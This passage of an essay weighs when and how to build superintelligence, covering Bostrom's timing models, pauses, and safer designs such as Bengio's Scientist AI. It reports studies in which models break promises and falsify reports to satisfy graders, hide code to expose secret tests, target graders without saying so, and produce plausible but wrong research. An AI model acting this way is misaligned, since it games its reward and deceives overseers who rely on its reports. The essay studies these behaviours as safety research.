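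This partly supports the commenter who asked Soares about serial steps on the capability side. If capabilities research has many serial steps, the period just before superintelligence will be longer, and safety researchers will have more of the time that Christiano values. But the same limits apply to AIs that work on alignment, so a million of them might not finish one of Soares's 25-year chunks much sooner than a hundred could. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person, however, could do 25 years of pure reasoning in three months, though thinking faster wouldn't shorten any experiments it needed to run.

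Better judgement could also speed up research, even if adding researchers stops helping, because it gets more progress out of the same computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at experimental "research taste", roughly the ability to choose informative experiments. The AI Futures Project's model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings, this happens in 51% of simulations. *TasteVal* finds that taste improves faster than those settings assume, doubling the value of computing power for every 4.6 points on Epoch's index of general AI capability instead of about every 8. With the new figure, the share rises to 88%. The study measures only some parts of taste and makes assumptions about the rest. But if its estimate is roughly right, limits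 on parallel work offer less protection against a sudden explosion than Trammell's argument might suggest.

Trammell proposes an experiment to help settle how far research can be done in parallel. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could also try it with alignment problems. If a thousand agents made hardly more progress in a month than ten did, Soares would have evidence that serial time is the bottleneck. If they made a hundred times as much, the case against faster progress would be much weaker.

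## Should the cost of delay to people alive now count?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, which a friendly superintelligence might be able to cure. People debating how fast to develop superintelligence mostly discuss whether it will turn out well, and rarely consider how many people alive today will live to see it.

How much these deaths matter depends on whose lives count. The impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people who will be born only if humanity survives. There could be so many of them that even a tiny rise in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any delay. Bostrom's best-known papers take this view. In 2003 he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential disaster less likely. In 2013 he argued that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point has at least a hundred times the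 value of a million lives. The person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, and for them a long delay can be as deadly as a failed launch.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows from the person-affecting view. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die without it. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the disease may kill the patient first. Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette, because people can safely decline to play that game.

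### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a friendly superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If a launch today has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

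(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence fails to cure ageing and adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%, so the 97% figure depends mainly on a huge extension of life.

A commenter took the model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that this reading would be highly misleading. The model shows only that a launch would raise average life expectancy. It does not account for how the gains and losses are shared, and it values a person's thousandth year of life as much as the next one. The commenter also pointed out that a plan to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would get the same score. Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people object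 to such unequal outcomes even if everyone starts with the same chance.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk is 95% today, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Launching now would give the average person 70 years. Launching in fifteen and a half years would give almost 790, because the risk would have fallen below 19% by then.

### How long to wait

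Bostrom's next model makes the launch date a choice. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* as safety work advances. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

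The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. *E*(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already below *p**, the best time to launch is now. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p** is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of work would lower the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss are equal.

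Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount of 3% a year for people who care less about the distant future, which makes a very long life less valuable and usually favours waiting. The second is that life after a successful launch may be twice as good, which favours launching sooner. The third is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many. He uses an estimate from health economics that value grows as length to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

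| Risk today | Share of risk removed each year | Simple model | With discounting | And with better lives | And with diminishing value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |

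The longest delays tend to come from safety work that is slow but still useful, because people don't need to wait long for fast work and gain little by waiting for work that achieves almost nothing. The results are fairly stable in the middle two rows. In the last row, the best delay varies between zero and 29 years depending on the assumptions, and in the final version people would launch with a 48% chance of catastrophe. Better lives after the launch can shorten the wait, but only up to a limit. With discounting and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch if the risk were above about 34%.

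Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait for better odds, so giving them priority favours an earlier launch. Another view is that a life is full at about seventy and gains little from further years. The young would then have the most to lose, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

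### Reaching the capability quickly and releasing it slowly

So far, safety work has advanced at a constant rate. Like Christiano, Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers can study the system they are worried about. He therefore separates the time until somebody can build superintelligence from any pause between that moment and full deployment. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence can be built in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the following year, then to 5%, and later to 2%.

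If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. With a 20% risk it lasts about nine months, and with an 80% risk a little over two years. Bostrom then lets people also choose when to reach the capability. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than the capability would otherwise have arrived.

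The slogan's two halves depend on each other. The table below uses the same scenario with a 50% starting risk and measures each plan by life expectancy, without discounting or the other refinements. The third column uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, and the fourth uses today's actual rate.

| Plan | Risk at launch | Expected years, 2.5% dying each year | Expected years, 0.75% dying each year |
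| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now, launch at once | 50% | 700 | 700 |
| Build now, pause 1.3 years | 26% | 1,000 | 1,025 |
| Build in five years, launch at once | 39% | 760 | 830 |
| Build in five years, pause 1.3 years | 20% | 960 | 1,070 |

If nobody is going to pause, hurrying to reach the capability makes even the people alive today worse off. If there will be a pause, hurrying slightly increases their life expectancy at Bostrom's death rate but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 26%. A plan can therefore be better for people alive now while making a good outcome less likely.

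The last column matters because the model's death rate is too high. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but only by moving many deaths from the distant future to the next few years, which makes a short delay look three times as harmful as it is. At the actual rate, waiting five years and then pausing is the best of the four plans. The correction also greatly changes the simple model. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, so with a 20% risk today, the best delay is about eleven years instead of eight months.

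Better information can also lengthen the pause. In another version of the five-year scenario, nobody knows the true risk at first, and researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by a fifth. The tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

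Whether anyone could pause for so long is a separate problem. Bostrom favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that the current lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months. Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways they could go wrong. For example, an early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to support a later one, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

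In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) thinks a pause would most likely lead to a lasting halt, because investment drives AI progress in the short run and a pause would destroy momentum that would be hard to restore. If the halt were permanent, the right comparison would be Bostrom's choice between now and never, in which people tolerate very high risks. But wolajacy also expects computer chips to keep improving during a pause, which suggests a long delay rather than a permanent end.

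### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. He calls Bostrom's statement of this limit a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions when someone objects. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later, if ever. In his introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover both, but dropped the impersonal half because of length and might never write it. He also warns that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

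Häggström also objects that the paper measures well-being and neglects what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, similarly complained that the surgery analogy took the decision away from the patient and gave it to a planner.

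Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient can study the odds and still make the final decision. He was describing how different dates for superintelligence would affect people's interests, regardless of who should choose the date. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't entitle a company to act on it, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate without consent.

Bostrom agreed that people want more than long and healthy lives. His paper takes love of family into account, but he expects the effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept some haste for their grandparents'. This doesn't account for any wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. He told Kulveit that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one possible part of a more complicated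 view. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper's slogans without its qualifications.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the view too implausible to be worth extending in this way. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this but said caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

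One commenter's calculation considerably strengthens Habryka's point, because it shows that a modest concern for future generations removes most of the case for haste. The commenter rebuilt the simple model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the purely selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives 1,120 expected years of life. People who accepted 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Every delay in the simple model grew by at least four years.

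The fully impersonal view implies much longer delays. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which people should wait until the yearly improvement in safety is no greater than the yearly risk of some other existential disaster. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, and the danger from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is in about 29 years, when the danger from AI is just under 1%.

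The person-affecting view also has defenders. One commenter noted that if more than 10²³ potential people each have significant moral weight, the billions now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, and called that a ghastly moral stance. Another said that creating happy people while existing ones suffer isn't obviously altruistic. Someone could accept either argument and still care about preventing extinction, which would also kill everyone now alive.

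The model has another omission that matters even if only living people count. Its worst outcome is death, but a commenter thought that partial success at alignment could be worse, for instance if a few powerful people controlled the AI and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. The risk of such outcomes would favour waiting, provided that people used the time to prevent them.

Bostrom also doesn't estimate how likely ordinary research is to defeat ageing first, though he shows that this would make waiting much less harmful. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if deaths before the launch fall to the level he expects after it and people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. When a commenter complained about the missing estimate, Bostrom agreed that longevity research would be a good way to reduce the harm of delay, as would cryonics,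 the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. But he thought progress on longevity had been slow and that few people wanted to be frozen, and he still gave no probability.

### The price of a month

A single capabilities project may bring superintelligence closer by days or weeks, so judging it requires knowing how much extra risk a week's gain would justify. If a launch succeeds and its cures reach everyone quickly, having it a month earlier saves about five million people, or 0.06% of those now alive. On the person-affecting view, a project that brings the launch forward by a month does more harm than good if it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The limit is lower if the launch may fail, because people who survive until a failed launch gain nothing from it.

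This is a strict limit. In the version of Soares's model with an uncertain deadline, losing two years lowered the chance of success by five percentage points, or about 0.2 points a month. A project with that effect would fail the test even if future generations were given no weight. It might pass if it brought forward only the capability and the developers then paused for longer, but its researchers would have to judge whether the developers would do so.

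On the impersonal view, the only benefit of saving a month is avoiding that month's risk of other existential disasters. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the limit is about 0.008 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the person-affecting one. Guesses about how much an extra year would improve safety vary by more than this eightfold difference, from about 0.1 percentage points to more than three. At the low end, a project that saved a month would easily pass the person-affecting test and roughly meet the impersonal limit. At the high end it would fail both tests, so the answer may depend less on whose lives count than on how much researchers could improve safety in the extra time.

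## Does it matter which kind of AI is developed first?

There may be several ways to build superintelligence, some much safer than others, so two projects that advance capabilities equally could differ in value if they make different kinds of system more likely. The arguments about timing don't account for this, because they treat superintelligence as a single thing that arrives sooner or later.

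Suppose superintelligence will arrive in the same year whatever anyone does, and the chance of a good outcome is 70% with one design and 50% with another. A project that makes the safer design five percentage points more likely to come first raises the chance of a good outcome by one point. In the version of Soares's model where each lost month lowers that chance by about 0.2 points, this gain would offset five lost months. Such a project could therefore bring superintelligence a few months closer and still do more good than harm.

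Developing the safer kind of AI first helps only if it stays safe as developers make it more powerful, and if nobody else builds the dangerous kind soon afterwards.

### How training shapes what a system aims at

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, thinks today's training methods give models goals that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he traces the problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, models imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, and pick up those goals in the process. In reinforcement learning, they get better at whatever earns a reward, which may not be what their developers wanted. Flattery is one result, because people often rate an answer they want to hear above a true one. Self-preservation may be another, because a system is better able to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. Bengio warns that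 such behaviour could get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this explanation. It examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards instead of what its developers want. The two aims usually produce the same behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To separate them, the researchers changed the model's information about what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

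They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same task. If each copy does what the grader rewards according to its documents, the model is reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. Stating the preferences in the task would be less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its answer.

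The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

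| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when its documents said that honesty was rewarded, and much less often when they said that finishing the task was, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. In harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code, the grader's influence also grew on average during the run, while the model's choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and a made-up European law changed much less. This difference makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents of any kind.

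The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking as training goes on. But it covers only one run and mostly coding tasks, and the trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers also had no equally capable model trained by a different method to compare with o3, so they couldn't show that another method would have been a safer way to reach the same ability.

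The behavior that training rewards also matters. Højmark and colleagues tested two models before and after training that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The variety of the training may matter too, because more varied training should favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 rounds of practice are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind is useful in 100 rounds. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, the trick is useful in one round. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

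*Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough. The variety needed and the initial frequency of reward-seeking have a roughly linear relationship on a log-log scale, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, variety only has to grow by a fixed factor to have the same effect.

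This reasoning gives reason to expect the effect Højmark's team observed, but it can't show how strong that effect is in a real company's training or which general strategy will win. As one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is also useful in many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honesty might spread in the same way. OpenAI found evidence that a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as honesty and openness to correction can have broad benefits. But a reward-seeking model might also do well on a test of honesty, and OpenAI reports elsewhere that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. A convincing study would train a model for good traits and then change its information about the grader, as Højmark's team did.

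### Agents whose reasoning people can read

Some researchers hoped that the easiest way to build powerful AI would also be a fairly safe one. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, made this case for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal step by step. He meant agents that divide a job into tasks people can understand and pass the results along in a form people can read. An early example was AutoGPT, which took a goal from its user and had a language model suggest and carry out each step.

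Christiano gave several reasons to prefer such agents. The model proposes steps that a person would approve of, so it isn't pursuing a measurable score that it could reach by cheating. People can see what the system is doing and intervene at any step. If more of the agent's ability comes from its structure, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thought this made deception less likely, because the risk grows with the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit.

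The argument depends on how developers train the agent. In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished rewards for a good process from rewards for a good result. For example, if developers reward an agent that keeps a company's accounts whenever the books balance, it can earn the full reward by deleting an entry that stops them from balancing, unless somebody notices. If an overseer instead judges each proposed step before the agent takes it, the overseer can reject the deletion. Christiano thought this second kind of reinforcement learning was about as safe as training a model to imitate people, and more likely to be competitive.

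Habryka doubted that agents would develop this way. He said that AutoGPT didn't really work, and he expected the fastest progress to come from training whole agents on complicated tasks with reinforcement learning. He thought few other approaches would produce systems that were harder to inspect or align. Christiano replied that such training would probably improve performance only marginally, and he expected larger gains from written reasoning and tool use.

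Christiano and Habryka were each partly right. Written reasoning and tools are now central to the strongest models, as Christiano expected, but developers improve both with large amounts of reinforcement learning, as Habryka expected. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), but that hasn't happened. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

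Readable reasoning still helps people catch such behaviour. The late version of o3, for example, often wrote out its decision to break the promise. But people can't rely on it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they sometimes targeted the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that it was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

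Christiano may still be right about the narrower claim that, for a given level of ability, a system is safer if it relies more on readable steps and less on a powerful model. That is a reason to value research that makes such steps more useful, but it doesn't justify a project that makes reinforcement learning on results more powerful, even if the product is also a language-model agent. Christiano guessed that faster progress on the agents he preferred was good on balance, but he strongly discouraged people from pursuing it as a way to improve safety, partly because success would attract more investment to AI in general.

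### A predictor without goals

Bengio wants to avoid the problem by building a system that makes predictions but has no goals, which he calls the Scientist AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: what a system can do in the world, how strongly it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They want to increase the system's intelligence while limiting the other two.

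*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Scientist AI. It would learn from much the same text as an ordinary language model, but software would first turn most statements into records that somebody made them, with the source and date. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs would count as observed facts.

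The predictor would then learn to give the probability that a statement about the world is true, even if nobody has checked it. To explain why somebody made a claim, it must consider that the claim may be true, or that the person may, for example, be mistaken or have a motive to lie. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. A shared false belief explains their words better than a flat Earth does, however many people say it.

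The calculation behind this is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Suppose a pill has a 1% chance of working. The predictor would expect to see enthusiastic adverts 90% of the time if the pill works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, because the seller wants to make money either way. Seeing the adverts raises the probability that the pill works to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

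A model that had learned to imitate the adverts might repeat their claims. For harder questions, a second component generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and people can inspect these statements along with the answer.

Developers would reward the predictor for fitting a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. If they rewarded it whenever a forecast came true, it might learn to make forecasts come true. For example, it could cause customers to withdraw their money from a bank by predicting that the bank will fail. Under the same rule, developers could not choose between versions of the predictor based on their effects on the world.

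The predictor could first serve as a check on agents that other companies have built. Before an agent acts, a separate program would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause particular harms. The program would block the action if it raised the odds of harm too far above what they would be if the agent did nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the Scientist AI, also proposes using it as a research tool for building superintelligence more safely.

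The argument for safety is statistical. To help cause a complex disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many answers, in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors would do this, and that training has no reason to favour them because it never rewards their consequences. Their main theorem says that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

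*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the upper bound would be 100%, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both numbers are small, but don't measure either in a real system.

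Companies mostly want agents, so in 2026 Bengio extended the plan. A program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then choose the best one. But the program may choose an action that the predictor has wrongly rated highly. Suppose one action in a million is harmful but looks both safe and extremely effective. Someone who considers ten actions will almost never come across one like this, but a program that compares ten million may well choose one.

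Bengio offers two remedies. The predictor would estimate how reliable its answers are, so the program could reject an action when the answer was unreliable. Developers would also use the same model to choose actions and to check them, so the part that chooses couldn't become much cleverer than the part that checks.

### Will the guarantees hold, and will they come in time?

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, says critics' two main concerns are that the safety guarantees may be weaker in practice than in theory and that frontier AI may advance too fast for the project to matter.

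Much of LawZero's own work supports the first doubt. Bengio and colleagues say what the software that sorts the data must achieve, but don't provide a finished method. If the data contain too little information about a new danger, even an honest predictor will miss it. The network might also contain information that it can't express in words, which could affect its answers while its explanations looked sensible. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still need a coordinated pattern of errors to cause the disasters they have in mind, but this is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are as small as they believe.

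The theorem also covers only a single predictor, not several that interact. The published proof doesn't yet extend to agents built on top of a predictor, which are the product companies are most likely to want. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can protect those agents.

LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Højmark's study had no such comparison. LawZero also plans to retrain existing models to behave more like the Scientist AI. This is quicker and could show whether they become more honest without losing ability, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees.

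Money is less of an obstacle than it was. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that LawZero began with US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that this funding will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to supply computing power in Canada. The money should be enough for serious experiments, but Wiblin puts the cost of a frontier-scale model in the billions.

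Time may be the bigger problem. In April 2026, Bengio was still describing the engineering and demonstrations he wanted done over the next year or two. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, LawZero may still be testing its design when companies are already using another kind of AI to build superintelligence. The predictor could be used to check existing agents before it could replace them, but it would have to understand the plans of agents that may be more capable than it is.

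Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so people should try several approaches, including ones that may come too late. He also thinks a system that learns the causes of things might reason better than today's models. Wiblin was sceptical because, if so, companies would have a strong reason to invest in the idea. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

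If Bengio is right about its abilities, the Scientist AI is capabilities research too. Other people could copy the predictor and leave out the safeguards, or tell an agent built from it to preserve itself. He accepts that technical safety can't prevent this. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than AI escaping human control by accident, and he wants international agreements to deal with both dangers.

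### Holding back only the most dangerous capabilities

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests choosing between capabilities rather than between designs. Most plans for an international AI project would give it control over all frontier development. Forethought objects that this would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

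It mainly targets AI that can do AI research, including chip design and programming for machine learning. Forethought argues that without this ability, AI would move more slowly from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence, and a small lead would be less likely to give one group power over everyone else. The international project would have a monopoly on very large training runs that aim to automate this research or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. They might need permission and have to accept inspections, or, in a looser version, only face penalties if they broke the monopoly.

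Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance promises to buy in order to speed up what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom". It gives these examples:

- forecasting, so that leaders know which capabilities are coming;
- policy analysis, to find possible responses and predict their effects;
- help with ethical questions, such as how to treat digital minds;
- help in finding agreements that benefit both sides, including treaties between rival countries;
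- rapid teaching, so that officials and the public can keep up.

Forethought would like AI to become superhuman in these narrow areas, as it is at chess, before it becomes more general or more dangerous. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that a small speed-up can be valuable if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose a tool for negotiating treaties is due three months after AI can automate its own research. A project that brings the tool forward by four months would give governments a month to use it before AI reached that point.

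One reader asked how anyone could define AI that "meaningfully" automates AI research. Forethought compares the problem to fraud, which governments can punish even though no law describes every form of it. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so inspectors could work inside those companies, which could still make large profits from permitted models.

This is a reasonable answer to companies that try to cheat, but it is weaker when a model gains a prohibited ability without anyone aiming for it. A model that programs and reasons well can help with AI research whatever its developers intended. Forecasting can also lead to prohibited abilities, since a model that predicts the results of experiments well has much of the research taste that could drive an intelligence explosion. The skills AI needs for safety research overlap even more with the prohibited ones. Forethought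 also acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work.

A ban on developing AI that automates AI research would have been easier to enforce before companies depended on such tools. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, so a ban would now probably have to take away a tool companies use every day. The distinction between AI that does AI research and other AI is still useful for judging narrow projects, such as collecting data to train an AI treaty negotiator, which adds little to anyone's ability to build AI. It is much less useful for judging a better general training method, which would improve both the negotiator and the automated AI researcher.

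## Should AI be made better at safety research?

AI that is good at safety research would also be good at much of capabilities research, which makes it hard to hold back only the dangerous skills. Some researchers instead want to speed up alignment-relevant capabilities, the skills an AI would need to do alignment research, so that AI can do much of the safety work before more dangerous systems arrive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the wider effort "AI for AI safety".

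Ordinary progress will probably supply some of these skills. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, doing conceptual work (such as deciding what alignment should mean and how to measure it), and making particular systems more aligned. He expects companies that automate capabilities research to end up with AIs that can also run alignment experiments, so the proposal is mainly about conceptual reasoning. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use this term for reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and answers can't practically be verified, so people must rely on argument. Models are usually worse at such questions because training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback.

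### Research that looks right but isn't

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) starts from a scenario described by Wentworth, in which a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI need not intend to deceive anyone, but it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the work on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The company thinks it has a solution, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late.

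Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had seen a harmless version of this in mathematics. When he asked models for new proofs, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and as the models improved, the flaws took him longer to find. AI has since become far better at proofs, which a computer can check step by step. The worry remains for conceptual research, because no computer can check whether an alignment plan will work on a superintelligence.

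One reader objected that an AI whose safety ideas are slop would also have useless ideas for improving itself. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change raises a model's scores, and discard it if it doesn't, but can't quickly test what the change will lead to several generations later. An unreliable AI could therefore help improve capabilities while giving bad advice about where those improvements would lead.

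Demski wants safety researchers to work on making AI more coherent, even though this would also make it more capable. For example, an AI should apply what it knows in every context, admit mistakes instead of defending them, and recognise when it doesn't know something. He accepts that this helps only if companies listen to their own AI about whether it is safe to go ahead. If they would ignore it, he agrees that giving them almost any useful idea about capabilities would be bad.

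The same reader pointed out that a project gains nothing if it brings helpful and dangerous abilities a day closer together. Safety researchers who just want a better assistant could hibernate for six months and wake up to one. A simple formula shows what the proposal has to achieve. Suppose a project brings forward by *a* months the date when AI can do good safety research, and by *b* months the date when AI becomes too dangerous for that research to continue. Safety researchers get *a* − *b* extra months of AI help, while people whose work AI can't speed up lose *b* months. If a month of AI help is worth *w* and a month of the other work is worth *h*, then

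value = *w*(*a* − *b*) − *hb*

When *a* equals *b*, the value is negative. If *h* is half of *w*, the project does good only if *a* is more than 1.5 times *b*.

### Handing over early

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider how to give safety work to AIs. They define full deference as letting AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. They think a company that is going to do this should choose AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed.

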